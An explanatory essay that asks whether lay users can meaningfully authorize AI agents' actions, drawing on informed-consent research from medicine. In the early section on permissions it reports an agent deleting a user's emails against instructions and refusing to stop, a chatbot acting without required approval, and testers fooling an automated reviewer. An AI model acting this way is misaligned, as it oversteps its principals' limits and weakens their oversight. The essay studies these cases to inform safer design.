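# Can non-experts give meaningful authorization for what AI agents do on their behalf?

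## How AI agents ask for permission, and what informed consent requires

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying a bill, sending a message or deleting a file. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person to approve. That person is usually a lay principal, someone without specialist knowledge on whose behalf the agent acts. Approval matters most for consequential actions, which are those that could harm anyone's finances, privacy, rights or safety, or that are hard to undo. Medicine has an older version of this arrangement. Doctors need informed consent to operate on patients who could not have worked out the treatment alone, and bioethicists have argued since the 1970s about what makes that consent valid.

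### From a request to an action

An AI agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text and needs tools to act. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that a tool is an operation offered by an outside service, such as reading an email or transferring funds. Each tool comes with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it takes. The model uses this information to pick a tool, then writes a request that fills in the inputs (for sending an email, the recipient and the text). The surrounding program passes the request to the service, which carries it out. The model then receives the result and picks its next step. One task can take many such rounds.

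The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools, lets an agent discover new tools from many services at once while it is running. No central authority checks that a tool's name and description match what the tool does, and even an accurate technical name may give a non-expert little idea of what will happen when the agent uses it. But every action is sent as a request, so a program can hold it until a person or an automated check approves it.

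Telling the agent in plain words to be careful is a much weaker safeguard. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

Developers now handle permission in four main ways, and most products mix them.

An **approval prompt** is a request to allow or deny an action, shown just before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one for a consumer agent that works inside a web browser. In manual mode, the newer version pauses before each action and lets the user allow everything on that website, allow the action once, or deny it.

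With **plan approval**, the person accepts or rejects a whole course of action before it starts. The older version of the same browser agent lists the websites and approach it plans to use. Once the person accepts, it works alone within that plan, but still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page.

A **standing rule** is a decision made in advance to always allow, always ask about or never allow a kind of action. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that lets Claude search and summarise email but not send it. The "ask" setting is only loosely a rule, since it leaves every decision to the person at the moment of action. The line between rules and prompts is also blurry in practice, because someone who answers a prompt with "allow everything on this website", probably in a hurry, has made a standing rule.

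**Automated review** has a model make the approval decision instead of the person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version OpenAI built for Codex, its programming agent. Codex does most of its work inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do limited damage. When it wants to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or refuses the request based on what the user asked for, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 reached the sandbox boundary, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route around four of the refusals, and the other three went to a person. Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review does not guarantee security,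 because testers managed to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Such a reviewer checks largely for overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the task the person set. Anthropic says the reviewing model in Claude Code, its programming agent, is meant to block anything that "escalates beyond your request", along with actions that seem to come from hostile text the agent has read.

The browser agent may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, even with its user's permission, so it does not ask to do so.

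### What the commercial agents offered in 2026

The widest comparison of these arrangements is Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). They reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 (20 papers and one open-source program) that let individual users set permissions. They also tested five commercial agents: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent; and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT chat mode and ChatGPT agent mode. In late May and early June 2026, they set up each agent with a fresh account and granted it access to a test Gmail inbox or a folder of files where the product allowed it. They ran tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission to see whether the withdrawal worked.

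The research systems mostly try to spare the user effort. Six accept rules in ordinary language, and another five have a model predict the rules from the request or its context instead of asking the user for them. Twelve enforce their rules with fixed code or by asking the user, rather than letting a model decide. Eleven write the rules in a formal language that a machine can check for consistency. No system does all of this, and only six clearly let a person change or revoke a permission later.

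Michael and Roesner found that four of the five commercial agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action covered by a permission, and they found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. At the other extreme, ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote machine, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

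The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking for approval, and the browser's log marked the action as needing none. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. Although a draft is fairly harmless, and a person who asks for one has arguably already permitted it, a user who had chosen "Needs approval" had no way of knowing that a model was now making some of the approval decisions, and could stop this only by disconnecting the tool.

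Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, that session kept the permission permanently, and anyone who reopened it from the app's history had the permission too. Codex was more open about automated review, with a labelled switch that was off by default, but the switch covered either every tool in the session or none. Most of the commercial agents were better than the research systems at letting people change permissions later. Still, Michael and Roesner concluded that the constant prompting created an appearance of control while users' actual control shrank.

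They could see these products only from the outside, and the products have changed since. OpenAI now lists intermediate settings for apps connected to ChatGPT, which let it read or take low-risk actions without asking. For some apps and accounts, OpenAI also offers "Allow all actions". Anthropic has gone further. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), automated review became the starting setting in Claude Code in August for most paying individuals and teams, and in October the company announced the same for most Claude apps. One of its reasons was that users approved 97% of the prompts they saw.

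Approval prompts are becoming the exception for a growing number of people, but the problem of informed consent remains. In its browser guide, Anthropic still advises people to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name. This leaves routine actions to the model and asks laypeople to judge the ones they will find hardest to assess.

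### The elements and purposes of informed consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as one party agreeing to another's doing something to them, under a particular description. So a patient who consents to a biopsy has not consented to whatever else the surgeon might do during the procedure.

Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, set out the five elements that the literature usually names:

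- Disclosure: the professional tells the patient the relevant facts.
- Understanding: the patient grasps them.
- Capacity, or competence: the patient is able to understand and decide at all.
- Voluntariness: nobody else controls the choice, by threats for instance.
- Decision: the patient agrees or refuses.

The disclosure requirement is what the party asking for consent must tell the person for the consent to be valid, and the understanding requirement is what the person must understand. Beauchamp and Faden limit both to material information. On their account, a risk is material if a reasonable patient needs to understand it to choose among the alternatives. Courts have also used other standards, such as what professionals customarily disclose or what the particular patient would consider relevant given their values.

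Beauchamp and Faden prefer a longer list of seven elements, which adds the professional's recommendation and separates deciding in favour of a plan from authorizing it. Going along with a proposal is different from giving someone permission to carry it out. Doctors have been unclear about this difference. In a 1982 poll that asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them, only 26% mentioned the patient giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and most seem to have thought of it as explaining things to the patient.

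Beauchamp and Faden distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, it is an autonomous authorization, which means that a person intentionally permits something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. In the second, it is any approval that satisfies an institution's rules, typically a signature on the right form. A mature fifteen-year-old may be able to give consent in the first sense but not legally in the second. An adult who signs a form without reading it satisfies the rules without giving an autonomous authorization. A logged click on "Allow" plainly meets the software's rules, but how often it is an autonomous authorization is an open question.

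The simplest reason to require consent, even though the doctor knows more, is that it protects patients from careless or overconfident doctors and research subjects from overzealous investigators. Patients also usually know and care about their own interests more than anyone else does. The reason that has predominated since the 1970s is autonomy, a person's authority to run their own life by their own plan. Protection and autonomy can conflict, as when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion. Doctors are not allowed to force the transfusion, even though it might save the patient's life.

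Neither protection nor autonomy fully explains the rules of informed consent. Patients are often wrong about medicine, so if the rules aimed only to protect them, experts could overrule them more often than they can now. Autonomy doesn't easily explain why doctors must respect a patient's refusal of a safe and useful operation when the patient has simply got a fact wrong, because such a refusal is hardly autonomous. Refusing treatment therefore seems to require less understanding than agreeing to it.

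The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a consent requirement that grows stricter when an intervention is riskier, more private or more bound up with disputed values, and when the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. A nurse drawing blood, for example, doesn't need to explain the remote risks of a clean needle. Patients may also leave some decisions to their doctors, although bioethicists usually disapprove of blanket permission to do whatever the doctor thinks best. For some risks, consent may be the wrong safeguard. When researchers study anonymized health records, the main danger is a data breach, which few individuals could assess, and better security and law would protect people more than a consent form would. These limits on consent matter because people sometimes understand poorly even after repeated explanation.

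### Where the comparison with medicine strains

A patient who consents to surgery waives a right over their own body, which allows the surgeon to do something that would otherwise be an assault. The effects fall mainly on the patient. A principal who approves an agent's action often does something different, giving the agent the power to change what the principal owes, owns or has promised. In the United States, according to *Anumati* (2026), the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act binds a human principal to contracts formed by electronic agents, even when the principal is unaware of them.

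Surgical consent usually happens once, with a professional in the room who can answer questions or notice confusion. Agent approvals can come many times a day, on a screen, and the text that explains the action may come from the same system that proposes it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that existing consent mechanisms assume a single event with a stated purpose, whereas an agent's task branches and involves retries. In the paper's example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through, other agents further down the line may continue anyway.

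Several harmless approvals can also add up to something the person has ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) focuses on this problem. For example, someone who has told an agent never to pass on financial details might let it copy figures from a bank statement into a spreadsheet and later let it share the spreadsheet with a club treasurer, and neither request would look wrong on its own.

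An agent that sends a message, shares a calendar or cancels a joint booking also affects people who never agreed to anything. The principal cannot give permission on their behalf, however well he or she understands what the agent will do. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whose consent should govern these effects. Medical consent is only a limited guide here, because patients mostly give up their own protection.

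Some of these differences are reasons to require less of an agent's principal than of a patient. Most agent actions are trivial, and many are easy to reverse, unlike surgery. Other differences are reasons to require more of the principal, or to seek authorization from someone else.

### The home insurance case

Consider an invented case. A retired man tells an agent to cut his household bills. After some searching, the agent asks him to approve replacing his home insurance with a policy that saves $380 a year, excludes flood damage and ends the old cover tonight. (The agent in this story can spend money; one under the browser agent's prohibitions could not buy the policy.)

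An approval prompt for the insurance switch may give the user every fact he needs and still leave him unable to judge it. He may not know whether his present policy covers floods, how likely his street is to flood, or whether his insurer would take him back the next day on the same terms. If he had approved a plan that morning to "find cheaper providers", the switch would arguably have fallen within it, even though he would not have been thinking about flooding. A standing rule to ask before spending money would require the agent to ask about the new premium, but not about cancelling the old policy, which spends nothing. Automated review might approve the whole switch, since he asked for lower bills and this lowers one.

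He has the capacity to decide, and nobody is threatening him, although tonight's deadline puts some pressure on him. The prompt discloses the exclusion, but it is unclear whether he understands it. If he doesn't, he would be clicking "Allow" only to save $380, without having decided to live without flood cover. Anyone else living in the house would bear the loss too.

What must he understand about this switch before his approval counts? What would help him understand it in the few minutes he is likely to give it? When would we learn nothing from his click, because he would have clicked the same way whatever the prompt contained?

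## Surveys of what patients and trial participants understood

The man in the insurance case has a few lines on a screen and perhaps two minutes. People who join a clinical trial, which tests a treatment on volunteers, usually get a written form and a conversation with a doctor or nurse. Since about 1980, researchers have surveyed trial participants on what they understood. These surveys are probably the best evidence of how much laypeople understand after an expert makes an ordinary effort to explain something.

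Researchers have studied routine care less, but patients' understanding there probably isn't better than in trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, argue that doctors may well explain a trial more thoroughly than a standard treatment. Surgical patients don't seem to do better. *Improving risk communication*, which tests visual aids for neurosurgical consent, cites earlier research in which patients remembered fewer than half of the risks, and fewer still as time passed.

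### The pooled figures

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) provides the largest body of evidence. It combined 103 studies published up to October 2013, covering 135 groups of people. Most groups were adult patients, but 34 were parents or guardians of children in a trial. Tam and colleagues left out studies that tried to improve understanding, so the figures describe ordinary practice. For each component of consent, they estimated the share of people who understood it.

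| Component | Share who understood | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| Nature of the study (that it is research) | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Voluntary nature of taking part | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
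| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Alternative treatment after withdrawing | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| That the trial compares treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| Placebo (an inactive treatment used for comparison) | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

Only 54.9% could name at least one risk, compared with 67.0% who understood the risks, perhaps because recognising a risk on a list is easier than coming up with one.

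People with less education were less likely to understand randomization and placebo, or to know that they were in a study and could leave it. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature and benefits of the study and confidentiality, or to name a risk. In low-income countries, fewer participants understood randomization, voluntary participation or the freedom to withdraw. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients there may be too afraid of their doctor's disapproval to refuse. If so, some of the "wrong" answers about voluntariness may have accurately described the patient's situation.

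Older participants understood the nature of the study and their freedom to withdraw better than younger ones did, for reasons that remain unclear. People in phase I trials, which are small early trials to find a safe dose, knew more than other participants about risks and withdrawal but less about the study's purpose.

Understanding had not improved significantly on any component in 30 years, nor since the World Health Organization issued guidelines for good practice in trials, nor in the most recent 13 years of data. Tam and colleagues offer four possible reasons: understanding may have reached its maximum, trials may have become harder to explain, investigators may not have tried hard enough, or the analysis may have lacked the statistical power to detect a change. The intervals in the table are wide enough that the analysis could have missed a modest improvement, though probably not a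 large one.

The 2021 review by Pietrzykowski and Smilowska also concluded that comprehension was low, but it adds little independent evidence because 12 of its 14 questionnaire studies were already in the 2015 pool. Two percentages that its discussion presents as its own results, 69.6% for understanding the study's purpose and 54.9% for naming a risk, are identical to the 2015 figures.

The review's pooled figure of 52.1% for understanding randomization is a poor guide to any particular clinic because it averages very different results. Correct answers about randomization ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group from a US study of an HIV vaccine trial. Understanding also varied within a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, where 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants.

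### Therapeutic misconception

In the early 1980s, the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues interviewed people who had joined psychiatric studies. Many believed that the researchers running the study would look after them as their own doctor would, a mistake Appelbaum's team called the therapeutic misconception. A doctor in ordinary practice chooses the drug and dose to suit the patient, but researchers running a trial may assign the drug at random, set the dose according to the study plan, and do some tests only for the research.

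Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception*, a report of a lecture by Appelbaum, gives the results of a 1987 paper on 88 trial participants. Sixty percent did not know that the study assigned treatments at random, and 44% did not recognise that they might get a placebo. Half thought the researchers would adjust their dose to their clinical needs.

One woman in a study of two drugs and a placebo knew the study's purpose, described the three groups without prompting and said that the assignment would be random. When the interviewer asked how the researchers would choose *her* medication, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance". She correctly defined "random" as "by lottery, by chance", but after thinking aloud she decided that her own study wasn't using random assignment.

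The misconception also occurs among cancer patients. In the second half of 1999, researchers sent a questionnaire to 287 adults who had just joined cancer trials at three Boston hospitals, and 207 replied. Conditions for consent had been good. Nearly half of the respondents reported discussions of an hour or more, respondents typically signed about six days after the first discussion, and 90% were satisfied with the process. Almost everyone knew that they could have declined. Yet 74% did not recognise that their trial involved non-standard treatment, 70% that the treatment was unproven, and 63% that joining might carry extra risk. These last three figures include people who answered "unsure".

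Some of the clinicians who had obtained the consent were confused too. Of the 61 who filled in the same questionnaire, only 28 agreed that trials exist mainly to improve the treatment of future patients.

Some of this confusion may reflect a real dispute. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, describe a workshop where specialists tried to write a test for the misconception. They discussed a question about whether a study is meant to help only its own patients, only future patients, or both. Everyone rejected the first answer, but they could not agree on which of the other two was right. They settled on a narrower definition, that people have the misconception if they don't understand that the *defining* purpose of research is to produce general knowledge, whether or not it may also benefit them.

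That definition leaves out people who understand what a trial is but are too optimistic about their chances. Bioethicists call this error therapeutic misestimation. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* gives the example of a professional violinist who badly underestimates the chance that a trial drug will damage the nerves in her fingertips. The seriousness of a misestimation depends on its size and the person's circumstances, and this one could end the violinist's career.

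Charles Lidz, who helped to identify the misconception, argues that it survives a good explanation because researchers and patients think about a trial differently. As Dunn and Palmer (2017) summarise his view in *When Does Therapeutic Misconception Affect Surrogates' or Subjects' Decision Making*, researchers think about a scientific design, while patients think about their own illness and fit whatever they hear into that. He does not consider poor disclosure or incompetence the main causes. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, for example, staff had told a cancer patient that a computer would select the treatment at random. The patient took this to mean that someone would enter a patient's condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate.

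### Evidence since 2024

No newer pooled estimate seems to have replaced the 2015 one. PLoS ONE published an update, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (2024), but retracted it the following year (*Retraction*, 2025), so its figures should not be used.

Newer single studies show the same unevenness. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, gave the Boston questionnaire to Swedish men who had been deciding whether to join a trial of surgery against radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Eighty men replied, including some who had refused. More than 80% were right about randomization and about their right to decline. Fewer than 40% knew that the treatments were not all standard or that the treatment under study was unproven, and only 12% answered correctly about added risks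 and discomforts. (The researchers collected these answers between 2015 and 2021, so they are older than the publication date suggests.)

Results elsewhere vary just as much. Only 26.3% of participants in a nutrition survey knew that it was research, according to *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas in Western Ethiopia*. People in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 on a standardized consent scenario, though that test has no validated cut-off for adequate understanding.

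### How many people understood everything?

A participant who understood withdrawal counts towards the 75.8% even if they got everything else wrong. So the share who understood every component must be lower than most of the numbers in the table. Tam and colleagues do not report that share, but their figures put rough limits on it.

Suppose first that the eleven components in the table are independent, so that understanding one makes a person no more likely to understand another. The share who understand all eleven is then the product of the eleven rates:

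0.758 × 0.747 × 0.747 × 0.740 × 0.696 × 0.670 × 0.662 × 0.641 × 0.629 × 0.533 × 0.521 ≈ 0.011

That is about 1%. If understanding is instead perfectly nested, so that everyone who understands randomization, the hardest component, also understands the ten easier ones, then 52.1% understand everything. The share can't be higher, because only 52.1% understand randomization.

The truth is probably between these two figures. Understanding does cluster in the same people. Less education, for instance, goes with lower understanding of four components at once, which pushes the share above 1%. But the clustering is far from perfect. Phase I participants were better than others on risks and worse on purpose, and the Swedish patients found randomization easy and added risk very hard. (The share could in principle fall below 1%, but only if people who understood one thing tended to misunderstand others,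 which would be an odd pattern overall.)

As a hypothetical example of moderate clustering, suppose half the participants have a 90% chance of understanding each component and the other half have a 44% chance. The average would be 67%, as in the table, and about 16% of people would understand everything.

Within a single study, the share of patients who answered every question correctly cannot exceed the share who answered the hardest question correctly, however the correct answers were distributed among patients. That share is therefore at most 12% for the Swedish patients and at most about 26% for the Boston patients.

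Tam and colleagues and Pietrzykowski and Smilowska both give a much higher figure, citing an earlier review as finding that about 50% of participants understood all components. But the abstract of that review, Falagas, Korbila and colleagues' *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (2009), reports that participants had an adequate understanding of a given item in about half of the studies (four of eight for randomization, for example), which does not tell us how many people understood everything.

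The difference matters a great deal for any standard that requires patients to understand every item. Suppose a clinic did far better than average, and each of eleven items was understood by 90% of its patients. If the items were independent, only 31% of those patients would understand all eleven, and the other 69% would fail the standard. Whether valid consent requires understanding every item is a philosophical question that the surveys can't settle.

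### What the surveys can and cannot show

Most of these surveys rely on memory. The Boston patients answered a median of 16 days after signing. The largest group in the 2015 pool, 1,789 people in a cholesterol trial, gave interviews about five years after the trial. Someone who understood the risks when they signed may have forgotten them by the time of the survey. In the pooled data, later testing was associated with lower scores on confidentiality and on naming a risk.

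Tests of recall can also overstate how well people understand a study. *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* describes a test with eleven factual questions and one that required an inference. Participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% answered the inferential one correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. One question is weak evidence, and it may just have been hard. Still, if the test had included only the factual questions, almost everyone would have seemed to understand the study.

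When people had to answer in their own words, they scored lower on questions about the study's purpose, voluntary participation and withdrawal, and on naming a risk. Tam and colleagues think open questions may measure understanding more accurately, since people can guess multiple-choice answers.

Some of the survey questions were ambiguous. Patients answering the Boston questionnaire had to say whether all the treatments "in my clinical trial" were standard. In the later-stage trials that compared a new treatment with a standard one, 18 of 29 patients assigned to standard treatment said yes, which counted as a mistake. They may well have been thinking of their own treatment, which was standard. The same ambiguity could explain part of the very low Swedish score on added risk, since some of those men were going to have ordinary radiotherapy.

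People also judge their own understanding poorly. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants' experiences* (Atal, Dunne and colleagues, 2018) tested 15 pregnant women in an Irish diabetes trial, who averaged 72 out of 100 on knowledge and 92 on their own rating. The two scales measure different things, so the 20-point gap is weak evidence by itself. The Boston result is stronger evidence, because people's ratings of their own understanding correlated only weakly with their scores (0.25). Their clinicians' ratings were not much better.

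The Swedish men who refused the trial felt less sure than the participants that they had understood which treatments were experimental, yet more of them knew that neither treatment had been proven best. Researchers who rely on self-reports can easily miss errors like this. Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases*, found that people in trials may say they understand a leaflet's wording about randomization very well, but the same people could still score low when tested on the idea.

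Few researchers use the best instruments for measuring participants' understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found only three instruments with strong evidence that they measure understanding reliably. One was validated mainly among people with low literacy in a single country, and another used actors in scripted videos. The Boston questionnaire was by far the most popular, although the evidence for it was weak. It takes about seven minutes, while two of the stronger instruments take 22 and 56 minutes. Researchers in these studies also meant different things by "understanding", from recalling facts to being satisfied with the process. Only twelve studies tested people before they consented, when mistakes could still be corrected.

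Finally, a low score does not show whether the patient or the explanation was at fault. Few researchers recorded the consent conversation, so a patient who can't name a risk may have forgotten it, misunderstood it or never heard it. Trials of different consent procedures would be needed to show what a better explanation could achieve. The surveys are good evidence that large gaps in understanding are common after ordinary consent, but much weaker evidence for any exact percentage.

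### Which components apply to an agent's request

None of the people in these surveys was approving an AI agent's action, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI agents. But many of the components the surveys measured have a counterpart when someone authorizes an agent.

The three hardest components, randomization, placebo and the comparison of treatments, mostly don't apply to AI agents. They are features of experiments, and an ordinary approval prompt involves none of them. Without them, the calculation for the remaining eight components gives about 6% if they are independent and at most 64.1% if they are nested. That is still low, but the figures for trials probably overstate the problem for simpler decisions.

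Risks, benefits, confidentiality and alternatives apply almost unchanged to authorizing an AI agent. In the insurance case, the risk is losing flood cover, the benefit is saving $380, confidentiality concerns which companies will receive the man's details, and the alternative is keeping his present policy. Understanding the nature and purpose of a study corresponds more loosely to knowing that clicking "Allow" will really buy one policy and end another tonight.

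Trial participants understood their freedom to withdraw best, but this finding applies poorly to AI agents. A doctor can explain the freedom to leave a trial in one sentence, because it is a single rule. With an agent, whether a person can reverse a decision depends on the action. The retired man surely knows that he can click "Deny", but he may not know whether he could get his old policy back after clicking "Allow".

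The therapeutic misconception may have the most worrying counterpart. The man asked for lower bills, and the agent might have compared only prices. He could read the flood exclusion and pass a quiz on it, and still assume that the agent would not have suggested this policy if his street were likely to flood. His mistake would be much like that of the woman who could define "random" but didn't believe it applied to her. If Lidz is right about the cause, a longer description of the exclusion would not correct this, because the man would read it as advice from someone who had already considered his situation.

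An agent's principal also needs to know things that a trial participant doesn't, such as whether a click permits one action or every later action of the same kind, and whether this approval, combined with earlier ones, adds up to something he has ruled out. The medical surveys don't show how well people would understand these things. The patients and participants surveyed also had much more help than an agent's principal gets. Consent meetings in the Irish trial averaged 32 minutes, and a nurse attended 18 of the 20.

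## Philosophical arguments about what a person must understand

Many of the people in those surveys had signed a consent form but still misunderstood something important about their trial. Whether they gave valid consent depends on what consent has to achieve. Philosophers call consent valid when it gives up a right, so that an act that would otherwise have wronged the person no longer does.

### The standard view

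On the standard view, people must understand everything that the other party must disclose, and their consent is invalid if they don't. The main codes of research ethics follow this view. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, for example, lists 26 items that researchers must explain, plus nine more for particular contexts, and makes researchers responsible for ensuring that participants have adequately understood them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, reject the standard view but read the codes generously. On their reading, participants need only a rough idea of how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are, not the exact odds of every harm.

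Defenders of the view that consent requires understanding argue that disclosure would otherwise be pointless. They disagree about which facts a person must understand. Some say the facts that affect the person's interests, and others say the facts that would sway the person's decision. A drug's serious side effects usually count under both standards, but the purpose of a study might sway someone without affecting their interests.

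Given the survey results, the standard view implies that a great many trials have gone ahead without valid consent, which most researchers would call a serious wrong. Yet trials continue much as before. Institutions tend to assume that people who receive adequate disclosure understand it. Bair calls this assumption the reception model in *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent* (2026).

Beauchamp and Faden also require a lot of understanding, but for a slightly different reason. In their first sense of informed consent, autonomous authorization, the person must understand, but the information can come from any source. A patient who is a specialist in her own disease might need no disclosure, though she must still know that she is authorizing something.

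Their second sense, approval that satisfies an institution's rules, can be present without the first, and the first can be present without it. If the retired man clicks "Allow" on the insurance switch because he mistakenly believes he is getting the same cover for less, the software records a valid approval, just as it would if he had understood everything. If he instead studies the new policy, decides he can live without flood cover and tells the agent so aloud, but the software accepts only clicks, he has authorized the switch even though the software has recorded no approval.

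Beauchamp and Faden treat autonomous choice as the benchmark for judging an institution's rules. They don't expect institutions to insist on perfect autonomy, since hospitals have to weigh one patient's need for counselling against the needs of other patients. But a company that records only clicks can't tell how far its own rules fall short of that benchmark.

Autonomy doesn't easily explain how to treat consent from people who could have understood what they were agreeing to but didn't bother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a patient who, through her own neglect, fails to understand a fair and simple explanation that she could have followed. It is hard to blame her doctor for that. In much of life, what matters is whether someone had a proper opportunity to choose well.

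### Sreenivasan's argument and Bromwich's reply

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in *The Lancet* in 2003 that the standard view of informed consent mistakes an aspiration for a minimum requirement. In his view, researchers should explain a trial in the hope that people will understand it, but a person's consent isn't necessarily invalid if they don't. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) sets out and criticises Sreenivasan's argument.

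Sreenivasan argues that strictly enforcing a comprehension requirement would stop a good deal of valuable research, so the requirement needs a strong justification. In his view, the most plausible one is that understanding allows participants to protect their own interests. But sometimes those interests are safe anyway, as in trials that have passed phase I and an ethics committee's review, and whose risks are worth taking for the participant's medical benefit alone. Someone who joins such a trial without understanding its risks has still acted in her medical interests, so he considers her consent "perfectly valid".

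Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial that compares two accepted treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. The exceptions are mostly projects that need only the results of ordinary care. Patients in those projects rightly think their care is meant to help them, so they have no therapeutic misconception for Sreenivasan to excuse. He also can't extend his argument to all low-risk research, because it treats ignorance as harmless only when a trial is no riskier than ordinary care.

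Sreenivasan also suggested treating uninformed consent like uninformed refusal. Bromwich thinks the two differ because only consent gives up a right. A patient who refuses out of ignorance may miss a benefit, but nobody has wronged her by leaving her alone.

Bromwich's main objection is weaker for household errands than for medical trials. A trial may add a procedure such as a biopsy, while switching to an identical policy for $50 less adds no comparable burden. If someone independent confirmed that the terms were identical, the man could approve the switch without reading a word and be better off. But the switch in his prompt gives up flood cover to save $380, and nobody independent has judged that trade good for him. Automated review isn't designed to make that judgement.

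### The unknown risk and the withheld risk

Millum and Bromwich base their case against the standard view on two imaginary trials of a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D.

In one trial, the researcher knows about risks A and B, but nobody knows about risks C and D. She discloses A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. The participant understands all this and agrees. His consent seems valid, since otherwise nobody could validly consent to an experimental drug.

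In the other trial, the researcher also knows about C but withholds it. She tells the participant the same things, and he understands them and agrees as before, but this time his consent seems invalid.

The two participants understand the same facts, so a difference in understanding can't explain why only one of them has consented. A defender of the standard view might answer that a participant must understand whatever the researcher knows and thinks relevant. This requirement gives the right verdict in both trials, but Millum and Bromwich ask why it should be true. If understanding matters because it helps people protect their interests, what the researcher knows should make no difference, since both men are equally exposed to risk C.

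Another possible revision, requiring the participant to understand everything he *could* find out, would have a very odd result. Suppose an acquaintance of the man in the first trial has just read an unpublished study that mentions risk C. The man could now learn about the risk, and under this requirement that alone would cancel his consent.

Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, argue that a researcher who withholds a relevant fact controls what the participant gets to consider, and so partly takes over a decision that belongs to the participant, even if she means well. They describe three researchers who in 1963 injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn. The physician who obtained most of the consents had told patients that the injection was a skin test for immunity.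 The researchers left out the word "cancer" because they didn't want to frighten anyone, which suggests they knew it might change patients' answers.

Millum and Bromwich derive a rule for disclosure from this. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if and only if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form the other person is likely to understand. For example, explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish is as bad as hiding them.

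Researchers who keep using an explanation they know people misread, when a better one is available, also risk invalidating the consent they get. The same point applies to a company whose own tests show that customers misread its prompts.

### Three things a person must understand

Understanding has a separate role in Millum and Bromwich's account. Giving consent is something people do with words or gestures, and they can't do it by accident. A patient who mishears a request to draw blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, hasn't permitted anything. Millum and Bromwich conclude that a person must understand three things:

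- that he is being asked for consent;
- how to give or refuse it;
- what he is being asked to consent to.

The list of what a person must understand doesn't include risks or purposes. Someone can sensibly agree to an injection and then ask about its risks, but can't agree to it without knowing that it is an injection. People also lend their cars without asking what the trip is for, and nobody doubts that they have given permission.

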